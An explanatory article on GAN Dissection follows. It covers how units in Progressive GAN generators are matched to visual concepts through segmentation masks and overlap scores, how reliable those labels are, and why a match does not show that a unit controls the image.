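# Matching the units of GAN generators to visual concepts, and whether the matched units control the image

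## What a generator's units are, and why a match does not show a cause

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from a collection of photographs to produce new images of the same kind. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates how likely an image is to have come from the collection rather than the generator. The generator builds its image in layers, and each layer contains many channels, called units. Some units are active in just those parts of the image where a tree, a window or a door will appear. Researchers have automated the search for such units and label each one with the object it accompanies. The label records that the unit's activity coincides with the object, but not whether the unit affects it, for example whether switching off a tree unit would remove trees from the image and switching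 it on would add them.

### The two networks

The idea comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. Both networks act on one quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real images x + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over random vectors z

Here z is the list of random numbers, G(z) is the image the generator makes from it, and D(x) is the discriminator's estimate, between 0 and 1, that x is a real photograph. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to raise V and adjusting the generator to lower it. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, the game has a single solution, in which the generated images follow the same distribution as the photographs and the discriminator can do no better than answer ½ every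 time. The proof does not cover networks of finite size, and De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) point out in *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* that GAN training is notoriously unstable.

The discriminator receives only finished images. V has no term for trees or windows, and it does not reward a generator for representing trees in a separate unit. If such units exist, they are a by-product of learning to produce convincing pictures.

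GANs are no longer the leading image generators. According to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it step by step, overtook them in quality and diversity soon after 2020. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the most advanced systems now as flow-matching models, transformer-based generators and systems that combine image understanding with image generation. Most experiments on GAN units date from 2018 to 2021. However, a GAN produces its image in a single pass, which makes the effect of an intervention easier to follow.

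### From a random vector to an image

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) presented a design that let convolutional GANs train stably. A convolutional layer stores its results as a stack of equally sized grids. Each grid, called a featuremap, holds the values of one unit for one image, and each cell in it corresponds to a region of the image being generated.

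The generator fills each cell in the next layer by taking a weighted sum of the values of all units in a small neighbourhood, often three cells by three, and passing the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The weights are the same everywhere in the grid, so a unit performs the same calculation in the top left corner as in the middle. A feature map is therefore a coarse map of where the unit is active, and one can lay it over the finished image to see what appears in those places. The generator of Radford and colleagues starts from 100 random numbers, turns them into a small grid with many units, and applies four convolutions that enlarge the grid into a 64×64-pixel image.

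*GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) splits the generator G at a chosen layer. The layers up to and including that one compute its output, r = h(z), and the remaining layers compute the image, x = f(r), so x = f(h(z)) = G(z). A unit is one slice of r.

The only input to f is r, so r as a whole causes the trees in the image. Bau and colleagues therefore take it for granted that r contains the information about trees, and ask how r encodes it. One unit could encode the trees alone, fifty units could encode them jointly, or the trees could depend on a combination of values that no single featuremap resembles.

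### Progressive GAN and the LSUN photographs

Most of the experiments use one family of generators, known as Progressive GAN. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (Karras, Aila and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. Training begins with images of 4×4 pixels. After a period at that size, new layers fade in and double the resolution, and this repeats up to 1024×1024 pixels for faces. The older layers keep learning throughout. Karras and colleagues argued that the early layers are likely to learn the large-scale structure first, leaving progressively smaller details to the later layers.

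They also trained generators at 256×256 pixels on photographs of scenes and objects, and later researchers analysed these models. In them, z has 512 numbers, and 15 convolutional layers turn it into a picture. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) gives the layer sizes. The fourth layer, layer4, has 512 units on an 8×8 grid, and layer5 has 512 units on a 16×16 grid. The fourteenth has only 32 units, but at the full 256×256, and the fifteenth outputs the three colour channels. A unit in layer4 therefore has 64 values to outline a tree, each corresponding to a square of 32×32 pixels.

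The photographs come from LSUN, a collection built at Princeton University (Yu, Seff and colleagues, 2015). It holds around a million images in each of 10 scene categories, such as kitchens and churches, and 20 object categories. Yu and colleagues downloaded candidates from Google Images, had online workers label a sample, and trained a classifier on those labels. The classifier sorted the clear cases, and the doubtful ones went into another round. Their checks put precision above 90% on average, so some images labeled as kitchens show something else.

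Each generator learns from one category of photographs. The kitchen generator trained on 2.21 million and the church generator on 1.26 million. LSUN labels each photograph as a whole and does not mark where objects such as ovens are. The generator does not receive the label either, so any unit that matches ovens formed without a person pointing out an oven.

### Matching began with classifiers

The automatic method for labelling units comes from work on image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph and output a category. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) first assembled a reference set called Broden by merging five existing image collections whose labels mark, mostly pixel by pixel, what each part of an image shows. A longer account, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), counts 1,197 concepts in Broden.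 A concept is any named visual class: a colour, texture, material, object, part of an object or whole scene.

The procedure runs the classifier on every Broden image and records the featuremap of each unit. It sets each unit's threshold at the value the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across all images. It then enlarges the featuremap to the size of the image, keeps the region above the threshold, and compares that region with the labelled area of every concept. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. A unit counts as a detector of its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

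An experiment in the 2017 paper shows that a network can lose most of its matches while its behaviour stays the same. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in a scene classifier, which replaced each unit with a mixture of all 256. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, which they read as a sign that training favours units that line up with concepts. But the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, and the network then gives the same outputs as before. The same algebra applies to a generator. If a rotation Q changes r to Qr, and f begins by applying the inverse of Q, every image is unchanged although every unit is different.

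### A unit in a generator cannot detect anything

A unit in a classifier can fairly be called a "detector" because it responds to something already in the photograph, such as a tree. A generator works in the opposite direction, producing the image from the activity of its units. In the kitchen generator, unit 381 is active where lamp shades appear, but Bau and colleagues noted in 2020 that it cannot be detecting them, because it acts before the image exists.

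This changes the method in one practical respect. Nobody has labelled the pixels of an image that the generator has only just made, so a separate network, the segmentation model, has to mark the trees in it afterwards. The reversal also changes how one may interpret a match. When two things vary together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. A generator has no path leading back from the image to the unit, so the trees cannot be the cause of the unit's activity. It is tempting to conclude that the unit must be the cause of the trees. But a common cause is always available, namely z:

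```
             +--> unit A  - - ? - -> +
random z --> |                       +--> later layers --> tree in image
             +--> unit B  ---------> +
```

The same random vector, z, drives every unit in the layer. If some feature of z switches on two units, A and B, but the later layers draw a tree from B and give A no weight, then A will still be active wherever a tree is about to appear. It will match the tree as well as B does but have no effect on it.

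Progressive GAN ties its units together in a second way. After each convolutional layer, the generator in the full version of the model divides every value at a grid location by the root mean square of all the units' values there. A large value in one unit therefore shrinks all the other units' values at that location. This alone can make one unit's value fall as another's rises, whatever each contributes to the image.

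### Three claims about a tree unit

"This is a tree unit" can mean that the unit's activation varies with the presence of trees, that the generator can't produce trees without the unit, or that the unit is enough to produce trees. A toy generator with two units, A and B, shows the difference. Suppose both units copy the same random number t, which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on), and the image has a tree exactly when t is 1. At least four rules in the later layers would produce this behaviour.

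| Rule in the later layers | A varies with trees | Trees need A | A suffices for trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a tree if B is on | yes | no | no |
| Draw a tree if A or B is on | yes | no | yes |
| Draw a tree if A and B are both on | yes | yes | no |
| Draw a tree if A is on | yes | yes | yes |

All four rules produce identical images in normal use, so matching cannot tell them apart, but interventions can. Ablation forces A to zero while t is 1, which tests whether A is necessary for the tree. Insertion forces A on while t is 0, which tests whether A is sufficient. In a real generator, both effects are matters of degree, measured as the amount of tree lost or gained, and the average causal effect (ACE) combines the two amounts in one number.

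Real units show the same gaps. In the kitchen generator, the activity of unit 314 varies with the presence of windows. Bau and colleagues used the unit's peak value alone to predict whether an image would contain a large window, and were right 78.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They also found many images with large windows in which unit 314 was not active, so other units presumably produced those windows. Unit 314 may well still help to draw the windows in images where it is active, but only switching it off in those images would show whether it does.

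In an early test from 2015, Radford and colleagues examined whether a generator needed a large group of units to draw windows. They drew 52 boxes around windows in 150 generated bedrooms and fitted a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict from the values in one layer whether a location lay on a window. Then they removed all 200 units to which the regression gave a positive weight. In new images, other objects replaced most of the windows. The generator evidently needed something in that group to draw them, but the experiment does not show what any single unit did.

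Whether activating a set of units is enough to produce an object can depend on where in the image they are activated. In 2018 Bau and colleagues forced 20 units in layer4 of a church generator to the same high value at one location after another. On buildings, a door often appeared in a size and style that suited the wall, but none appeared in the sky or on trees. They traced the effect through the generator and found that the same change to layer4 altered the final layers more on buildings than near trees or sky.

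## How a unit is matched to a concept

Dissection measures how closely the areas where a unit is active match the areas where a concept, such as trees, appears. It requires a trained generator, a segmentation model and random vectors. Because it changes nothing inside the generator, the measurement describes normal use only. Bau and colleagues published the method for generators in 2018 and revised it in 2020. The revision kept the same steps but changed the rule for when a unit counts as active. This rule limits which concepts a unit can match.

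### From a random vector to two masks

The procedure begins with a random sample of vectors (1,000 in 2018). For each vector, the generator produces an image as usual, and the program saves the feature map of every unit in the chosen layer.

The segmentation model takes this image and returns one mask per concept. Each mask is a grid the size of the image, with a 1 at every pixel where the model detects the concept and a 0 elsewhere. Both versions of the method use a network called Unified Perceptual Parsing, which was trained on ADE20K, a set of scene photographs labeled pixel by pixel. The score is computed from these masks, so any mistake in them affects it directly.

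In 2018 this model could mark 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues wanted finer parts, so they drew a box around each connected patch of an object and treated its top, bottom, left and right halves as four more concepts. The label "chair-b" stands for the bottom half of a chair. By 2020 the list had grown to 1,825 concepts, including 11 colours. Bau and colleagues counted 1,452 of these as parts, and halving 335 object classes in four ways would account for 1,340 of them. A "part unit" in the results therefore often matches one half of an object rather than a named part such as a handle.

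The featuremap still has to be enlarged to the size of the image. In layer4 it has 64 values, while the image has 65,536 pixels. In 2020 Bau and colleagues enlarged the featuremap by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest values. The resulting smooth map can show where a table is and roughly how large it is, but not the shape of its legs. The program then sets every pixel above a threshold to 1 and every other pixel to 0, which gives the unit the same kind of mask as the concept.

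### The overlap score

The score compares the two masks over the whole sample:

IoU(u, c) = average number of pixels in both masks ÷ average number of pixels in at least one mask

Here u is the unit, c is the concept, and both averages are taken over all the sampled images. For example, in an image of 8×8 cells, the unit might be active in 10 cells and the concept might cover 12, with 8 cells belonging to both. In the drawing, # marks a shared cell, u a cell where only the unit is active, and c a cell that only the concept covers.

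```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  c  c  c  .  .  .
.  .  #  #  #  c  .  .
.  .  #  #  #  .  .  .
.  .  u  #  #  .  .  .
.  .  u  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

The two masks together cover 10 + 12 − 8 = 14 cells, so the IoU is 8/14, or 0.57. Real units rarely score close to this, even though these two masks look only roughly alike.

The formula adds up the areas across images before dividing. Suppose that in a second image the unit is active in six cells and the concept is absent. The shared area stays at 8 cells, the covered area rises to 20, and the IoU falls to 0.40. Scoring each image separately and averaging would give 0.29. Images with large objects therefore count more than images with small ones, and a unit's score falls whenever it is active in an image without the concept.

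The program repeats this for every concept and labels the unit with the highest-scoring one, provided the score passes a cutoff. Each unit gets at most one label, so a unit that overlaps sofas and cushions almost equally well is counted under only one of them. The program's scores can also be used to rank all units for a single concept, and later experiments use this ranking to choose units for ablation.

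### Choosing the threshold by information

With a very high threshold only a few scattered pixels remain in the unit's mask, and with a very low one the mask can cover half the room. In 2018 Bau and colleagues let the data settle the matter for each pair of unit and concept separately. They chose the threshold t that gives the largest value of

I / H = mutual information of the two masks ÷ joint entropy of the two masks

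The joint entropy, H, measures how uncertain one is about both masks at a randomly chosen pixel. The mutual information, I, measures how much of that uncertainty the masks have in common, so that learning the value of one helps to predict the other. The ratio is 0 for unrelated masks and 1 if each mask determines the other completely. (It is also 1 for two masks that are exact opposites, but these share no pixels and have an IoU of 0.)

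In the 8×8 example, the concept covers 12 cells whatever the threshold. Suppose that three candidate thresholds produce these masks for the unit:

| Threshold | Active cells | Cells shared with the concept | I/H | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 5 | 4 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Middle | 10 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Low | 24 | 11 | 0.15 | 0.44 |

The rule picks the middle threshold. Bau and colleagues chose the threshold on images separate from those used to compute the final IoU, so that tuning it would not inflate the score.

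A unit then counted as matched if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy above 0.75. Pixel accuracy, in the usual sense, is the share of pixels on which the two masks agree, including those where both are 0. In the worked example it is 58/64, or 0.91. The accuracy condition guards against very broad masks. If a ceiling fills a fifth of every image, a mask that covers the entire image has an IoU of 0.20, which is above the threshold, but its pixel accuracy is also 0.20, which is too low to match.

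A unit can still meet both conditions by chance. If a unit is active on a random 10% of pixels and an unrelated concept covers 15%, they share 1.5% of the pixels and together cover 23.5%. The IoU is 0.064 and the masks agree on 78% of pixels, so the pair passes. When unrelated masks each cover less than half the image, the two conditions together keep the IoU below 0.08. The IoU of unrelated masks also never exceeds the fraction of the image that the smaller one covers, so a concept that covers 1% of pixels cannot score above 0.01 by chance. A score of 0.07 is therefore fairly strong evidence of a match for a small concept but weak evidence for a large one.

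Misleading matches are more likely to come from objects with a fixed place in the picture than from pure chance. Ceilings are nearly always at the top of an indoor photograph, so a unit that is active at the top of every image will overlap them. Bau and colleagues found just two matched units in the first layer of a living room generator, and described both as biased towards the ceiling. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) reports the units' scores as 0.10 and 0.07.

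### The top one per cent, and the ceiling it puts on IoU

In the 2020 version, Bau and colleagues dropped the search and set one threshold per unit, at the value the unit exceeds on 1% of all pixels across all images. They compared the resulting mask with every concept and kept matches with an IoU above 0.04. They had used the same approach for classifiers in 2017, with 0.5% instead of 1%.

One per cent of the area comes to 655 pixels per image on average, less than one cell of a layer4 featuremap. Because this is an average, a unit can still cover 10 of the 64 cells in one image if it stays below its threshold in about fifteen others.

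The fixed area of a unit's mask limits its IoU with a concept. Suppose the mask covers a fraction a of all pixels and the concept covers a larger fraction b. Their intersection is at most a and their union is at least b, so the IoU cannot exceed a/b. If a is 1% and b is 20%, the IoU is at most 0.05, even if every pixel in the mask lies on the concept. If the concept is smaller than the mask, the limit is b/a.

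| Share of all pixels that the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Can it pass 0.04? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | yes |
| 1% | 1.00 | yes |
| 5% | 0.20 | yes |
| 20% | 0.05 | yes, barely |
| 30% | 0.033 | no |

A concept that covers more than 25% of the pixels therefore cannot have a matched unit. If sky fills more than a quarter of the pixels in a set of church images, no unit will be labeled "sky", however closely its activity follows the sky, so a missing label is not evidence that the generator lacks such a unit. The upper half of a large object may still have a matched unit when the whole object cannot. For example, a wall that covers 30% of the pixels cannot be matched, but its upper half covers 15% and has a limit of 0.067.

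The same IoU can also correspond to very different amounts of overlap, depending on the concept's size. If a unit has an IoU of 0.05 with a concept that covers 20% of the pixels, its whole active region lies inside the concept. If the concept covers only 1%, less than a tenth of the active region does. Ranking concepts by IoU under this rule therefore partly ranks them by size.

The 2018 rule does not have this cap, because the unit's mask can grow with the concept. But it gives a unit a different mask for each concept, which makes it harder to say in general where the unit is active. A single fixed mask is simpler and gives every unit in every network the same active area. The published software appears to let users choose between the two. Its documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists a threshold option that accepts either a number between 0 and 1 or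 "iqr", presumably the information quality ratio, another name for I/H.

### Tables, sofas and the scale of the scores

Bau and colleagues illustrated the method in 2018 with two units that match furniture. Unit 65 in layer3 of a dining room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, and unit 37 in layer4 of a living room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. The tables in the ten images where unit 65 is most active vary in colour, material, shape, viewing angle and the amount of clutter on them. Bau and colleagues concluded that being a table was the only obvious thing the unit's active regions had in common.

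These scores are high for this method, although the maximum is 1. On the project page for Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues show classifier units with scores from about 0.09 to 0.29, under the older threshold rule. A unit with a low IoU can still indicate that an object is present, even if its active region outlines the object poorly. In 2020 they examined a unit in a scene classifier with an IoU of only 0.09 for airplanes. Using only this unit's peak value, they could tell photographs of airplanes from photographs of other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

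Scores from the two versions cannot be compared directly. Under the 2020 rule, a unit could score 0.34 for tables only if tables covered less than 3% of all pixels, which seems unlikely in pictures of dining rooms.

Both furniture units share their layers with many others that match the same object. In the dining room layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and in the living room layer, 65 of 512 match sofas. The sofa count must include units that match halves of sofas, because the chart of that layer in *On the Units of GANs* shows no concept with more than about 24 units. When this many units match one object, the matches don't show what each unit contributes to drawing it.

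### Where in the generator the matches are

Bau and colleagues dissected the layers of the living room generator. They used the 2018 rule to get the following counts for four layers. The grid sizes follow from the design of Progressive GAN.

| Layer | Grid | Units | Object units | Part units | Material units | Share of units matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 4×4 | 512 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.4% |
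| layer4 | 8×8 | 512 | 86 | 149 | 10 | 48% |
| layer7 | 32×32 | 256 | 59 | 48 | 9 | 45% |
| layer10 | 64×64 | 128 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 30% |

Units for whole objects are most common in the middle layers of the generator, from layer4 to layer7. From layer10 onwards, units for materials, edges and colours are more common. Bau and colleagues compared this with classifiers, where what single units represent also changes from layer to layer. In a classifier, though, they found most object units in the last convolutional layers, next to the output.

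Part of the decline after layer4 is due to layer size. Layer7 has half as many units as layer4, but 23% of them match a whole object, compared with 17% in layer4. It also covers slightly more kinds of object, 13 compared with 11. The number of part units falls sharply between the two layers, from 149 to 48.

There are two possible explanations for why layer1 has almost no matches. Bau and colleagues described the layer's output as still entangled, meaning that the information about objects is present but mixed across units. The layer's grid is also very coarse. Each of its 16 cells covers 64×64 pixels, so a mask made from them will fit a large ceiling better than a small lamp. Coarseness cannot be the main obstacle at the next grid size, 8×8, because the table unit that scored 0.34 is in a layer of that size.

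### Different scenes, different concepts

The concepts that find a match depend on the photographs the generator learned from. For layer4 of four generators, Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts that had at least one matching unit:

| Generator | Object concepts | Part concepts | Material concepts | Examples of units, with IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference room | 12 | 27 | 4 | table 0.30, bottom of person 0.21, seat 0.13 |
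| Dining room | 10 | 29 | 2 | table 0.31, left of chandelier 0.21, left of chair 0.19 |
| Kitchen | 6 | 34 | 2 | bottom of cabinet 0.15, top of stove 0.12, bottom of chair 0.11 |
| Church | 7 | 13 | 2 | tree 0.32, grass 0.25, dome 0.07 |

As expected, the kitchen generator has units that match stoves, and the church generator has units that match domes. The conference room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies. The kitchen generator also has units for the legs of tall stools, which are labeled as the bottom of a chair because the list of concepts has nothing more specific. Parts outnumber objects in every row, partly because the method counts four halves of each object as possible parts.

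On the project page for their 2018 paper, Bau and colleagues write that church unit 43 "draws domes" and unit 14 "draws grass". Matching alone cannot justify the word "draws", because it measures only overlap. For unit 43 the overlap is 0.07, which is well above chance if domes take up a small part of the pictures.

Under the 2020 rule, layer5 of the kitchen generator matched more object and part concepts than any other layer. Bau and colleagues reported 19 object units, 41 part units, one material unit and six colour units in it, but these are probably counts of concepts, not units. The same paper notes that ovens and chairs each match many units, which would leave few of the 19 for other objects. A similar chart for a kitchen generator in Bau's doctoral thesis, *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), lists 14 objects, 33 parts, one material and six colours, with up to 18 units for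 a single concept. The number of matched units in layer5 is therefore unknown unless the 2020 figures do count units, in which case it is 67 of 512, or 13%.

### How training changes the matches

Progressive GAN combines several changes to earlier training methods. Bau and colleagues used dissection to see how two of them affect the units, comparing three generators of bedroom images. The first was a baseline. For the second, the discriminator also received a statistic of how much the images in a batch vary, which helps it detect when the generator keeps producing similar images. The third added pixelwise normalisation, which divides the units at each location by their root mean square. All counts are for layer4.

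| Generator | Object units | Part units | Material units | All matched units | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 74 | 84 | 9 | 167 | 24 |
| With batch statistic | 55 | 128 | 6 | 189 | 34 |
| With pixelwise normalisation as well | 82 | 128 | 16 | 226 | 33 |

The batch statistic raised the number of different concepts by more than 40%, and pixelwise normalisation raised the number of matched units by a further 19%. Image quality improved at both steps, according to a measure that compares the statistics of generated and real images. Bau and colleagues noted that better generators had more interpretable units.

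Three generators are weak evidence for such a trend, and the details are less regular than the totals. With the batch statistic, the number of units for whole objects fell from 74 to 55, and the total rose only because more units matched parts. The best score for a bed unit dropped from 0.18 to 0.11 before rising to 0.29 in the third generator. Pixelwise normalisation ties the units of a layer together, so it could also change how well they match objects without changing what each unit contributes to the picture.

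In 2018 Bau and colleagues dissected a bedroom generator at successive checkpoints and found that the number of units matching objects, the number of object classes and the average IoU all rose during training. They took this as a sign that the generator gradually learns the structure of a bedroom. However, the early checkpoints of a Progressive GAN produce only small, low-resolution images, in which a segmentation model has less to recognise, so some of the rise may come from the images becoming easier to label.

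## How reliable the labels are

A label such as "sofa" describes where a unit is active, and that description can be wrong regardless of how the unit affects the image. In 2018 Bau and colleagues compared the labels from dissection with the words people chose for the same units. Others have since tested the overlap score and questioned whether a single unit is the right thing to label.

### Comparing the labels with people's descriptions

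The comparison used the 512 units in layer4 of a living room generator. For each unit, Bau and colleagues highlighted the active patches in the images where the unit was most active, and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe the patches in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions, 3,728 in total. For 201 units, at least half of the descriptions used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". Bau and colleagues then asked workers in a second round whether the dissection labels for these 201 units were accurate.

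| Result | Units |
|---|---|
| All units in the layer | 512 |
| People agreed on a word | 201 |
| Dissection also gave a label, with an IoU above 0.05 | 154 |
| That label was the same word | 104 |
| Most raters accepted that label | 149 |

In most of the 50 cases where the words differed, the two labels were close. Dissection gave "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa", and "painting" where they wrote "picture". Bau and colleagues describe these as slight shifts in specificity. Their list also includes "curtain" for "window", a larger difference because these are separate objects. Someone who wants to remove the windows from a room would need to know whether the unit matches windows or curtains.

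Raters accepted 97% of the 154 labels, but this figure leaves out the 47 units that people could name and dissection could not. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 149 of 201, or 74%. An earlier test on a scene classifier gave a similar result. Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images per unit and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the dissection labels and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the available colours and textures were too few to describe what the units responded to.

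The check on the generator also leaves out labels for units that people could not agree on. Dissection matched 245 units to concepts in layer4 of a living room generator. If the check used the same generator, at least 91 of those labels, more than a third, belong to units for which no single word appeared in at least half of the descriptions. Some of these labels may still be correct, because many units in the layer match one half of an object, such as the lower half of a chair, and people rarely have a word for that.

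### Ceilings, letterboxes and distorted bedrooms

Raters rejected five of the 154 labels. In these cases, people had seen only the 20 images in which the unit was most active, while dissection had used 1,000. One unit was active mostly on sofas in its top 20 images, so people called it a sofa unit. Across all 1,000 images it was active mostly on ceilings, so dissection labelled it "ceiling".

The error here may be giving the unit only one label, so it is not clear that dissection's label is wrong. "Sofa" describes the unit's strongest activity, and "ceiling" describes its more common activity. The 2018 method also sets a separate threshold for each concept, so a low threshold may suit the ceilings and a high one the sofas.

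Some of the 47 units without a confident label follow a regular visual pattern for which the segmentation model has no suitable concept. Unit 11, for example, is active on white bars at the top and bottom of the image, like those around a widescreen film on an older television. People recognised this letterboxing easily, but the model cannot mark it.

Unrealistic images cause a different kind of error, because the segmentation model learned from photographs and becomes unreliable when a generated image looks too little like one. Bau and colleagues found this in bedrooms generated by a WGAN-GP, an earlier type of GAN that Karras and colleagues had trained as a baseline. Their dissection method labeled some of this generator's units "sky", "ground" and "building", which seldom belong in a bedroom.

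To remove such labels, Bau and colleagues scored each unit by the realism of the images in which it was most active. They used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones. A lower FID means more realistic images. Ignoring units with an FID of 55 or more removed the spurious concepts. The cutoff has to suit the generator, and the filter works only when wrong labels coincide with visibly poor images. A wrong "cushion" label in a bedroom would also be harder to notice than a wrong "sky" label.

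The segmentation model makes many errors even in ordinary use. In 2020 Bau and colleagues reported a mean IoU of 54.2% for materials, 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. Mean IoU measures the overlap between the model's mask for each class and a mask drawn by a person, averaged over the classes. Every class normally has equal weight, so rare objects can pull the average down, and the model probably does much better on common objects such as sofas and beds.

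These errors limit the score a unit can reach. If a unit's active region exactly matched the lamps a person would outline, its IoU with the model's lamp mask would equal the model's own IoU for lamps. That score would be 0.23 if the model did as well on lamps as on the average object, and as well on generated images as on photographs. Random errors in the masks therefore make units look worse than they are. Labels can also be wrong because of systematic errors. For example, if the model marked every bright rectangle on a wall as a window, a unit for bright rectangles would be labeled "window". The same model also measures the effects of switching units on and off, so its mistakes affect those experiments too.

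### Tests of the overlap score

Even with perfect masks, the score could favour the wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) used two simple checks to test 18 ways, including IoU, of scoring how well a concept describes a unit. The tests covered image classifiers and language models.

The Missing Labels Test deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow. The Extra Labels Test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes the concept too broad. If the original concept describes the unit well, a sound score should fall in both cases. Oikarinen and colleagues passed a score if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, more than 90% of the time.

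The 8×8 example from the matching method's description shows why some scores fail. The unit is active in 10 cells, the concept covers 12, and they share 8. The table compares IoU with a simpler score, the share of the unit's active cells that lie on the concept. The last two rows use averages over random changes.

| Concept's mask | IoU | Share of active cells on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| As drawn, 12 cells | 0.57 | 0.80 |
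| Half of its cells deleted | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 12 random cells added | 0.33 | 0.85 |

The IoU falls in both cases. The simpler score rises when the concept becomes too broad, because a larger mask can only cover more of the unit's activity.

IoU fell in 93.6% of cases with missing labels and 99.8% of cases with extra labels, so it passed both tests. The only other scores to pass were correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the tests a minimum requirement, and passing them does not prove that a score is reliable.

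Oikarinen and colleagues also compared the scores on units whose function they already knew, such as the output units of a classifier, each of which stands for one category. A good score should rank the correct concept for each unit above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing is near 0, correlation reached 0.88 and IoU 0.81. They attribute IoU's lower result to its threshold, which reduces a unit's activity to on or off, discarding its strength.

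The human check showed raters only each unit's most active images. This amounts to measuring the simpler score in the table, which Oikarinen and colleagues call recall. Recall failed the Extra Labels Test in every case. Raters who see ten highlighted sofas can accept "furniture" as readily as "sofa", because they never see the tables and chairs on which the unit is inactive. The 149 accepted labels are therefore unlikely to be plainly wrong, but some could be too general.

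A generator unit can pass the IoU threshold with a label that is too narrow, because under the 2020 rule its mask covers only 1% of all pixels. Suppose sofas cover 20% of the pixels and a unit's whole mask lies on sofas. Its IoU with "sofa" is 1/20, or 0.05. Now suppose that 55% of the mask lies on the upper halves of the sofas, which cover 10% of the pixels. The IoU with "top of sofa" is 0.55/10.45, or 0.053, so the unit gets that label even though the other 45% of its mask lies on the lower halves. Some units labeled as object parts in the 2020 results may therefore respond to whole objects.

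### Windows without the window unit

A label can be accurate where a unit is active even if the unit is active for only some of the objects the label names. The clearest example is window unit 314 in the kitchen generator. Bau and colleagues tested whether the unit's peak value predicted large windows, using 800 images in which windows filled more than 5% of the area, according to the segmentation model, and 800 in which they did not. With a threshold of 8.03, the predictions were 78.2% accurate.

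If that accuracy refers to these 1,600 images, the prediction was wrong for about 349 of them. Bau and colleagues do not report how many of these errors were missed windows and how many were false alarms. If all of them were missed windows, the unit would have missed 44% of the large windows, the highest share possible. They show two kitchens where the unit was inactive even though there were large windows.

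These kitchens show, without any intervention, that unit 314 is not necessary for windows in general. Where the unit is inactive, switching it off changes almost nothing, so the windows in those images cannot depend on it. Switching it off could at most remove windows from images in which it is active, and it might not do even that, since the units that draw windows in other images might also draw them there.

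The same reasoning applies to any matched unit, and a low overlap score (IoU) can be a sign of the problem. Each window that appears while the unit is inactive adds to the concept's area but not to the shared area, which lowers the IoU. A blurred outline or activity in the wrong place can also lower the score, so one would have to look at the images to find the cause.

### Whether single units are the right thing to label

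Dissection assumes that individual units, rather than mixtures of them, correspond to concepts. This was in doubt when Bau and colleagues introduced the method in 2017, because earlier researchers had found that random combinations of units seemed as meaningful as single ones. If they are, examining single units is arbitrary, and replacing each unit with a random mixture should leave the number of matched concepts about the same.

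Bau and colleagues designed the rotation experiment to test this. The number of matched concepts fell by 80%. They also tried partial rotations, which mix the units only slightly, and found that the number of matches fell as the rotation increased.

Whether concepts line up with single units depends on the design of the network. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment on three image classifiers. In a standard ResNet-50, rotation again reduced the share of units that matched a concept. They also trained a version without the final ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, in each block of layers. Rotation did not change the share of matching units in this version, and it increased the share in ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks a function at the end of each block. Before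 rotation, both of these networks had far fewer matching units than the standard ResNet-50.

Godfrey and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units before it generally changes the result in a way that no mixing afterwards can undo. The only exceptions are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number, which both keep the units separate. The ReLU therefore distinguishes single units from random mixtures of them.

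The generator in Progressive GAN uses a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of removing them. Godfrey and colleagues showed that the same result holds for this function, which gives some reason to expect concepts to line up with units in a generator too. But pixelwise normalisation may weaken that expectation, and at least does not support it, because a rotation does not change the root mean square it divides by. Both rotation experiments used classifiers, and the result for a generator could differ.

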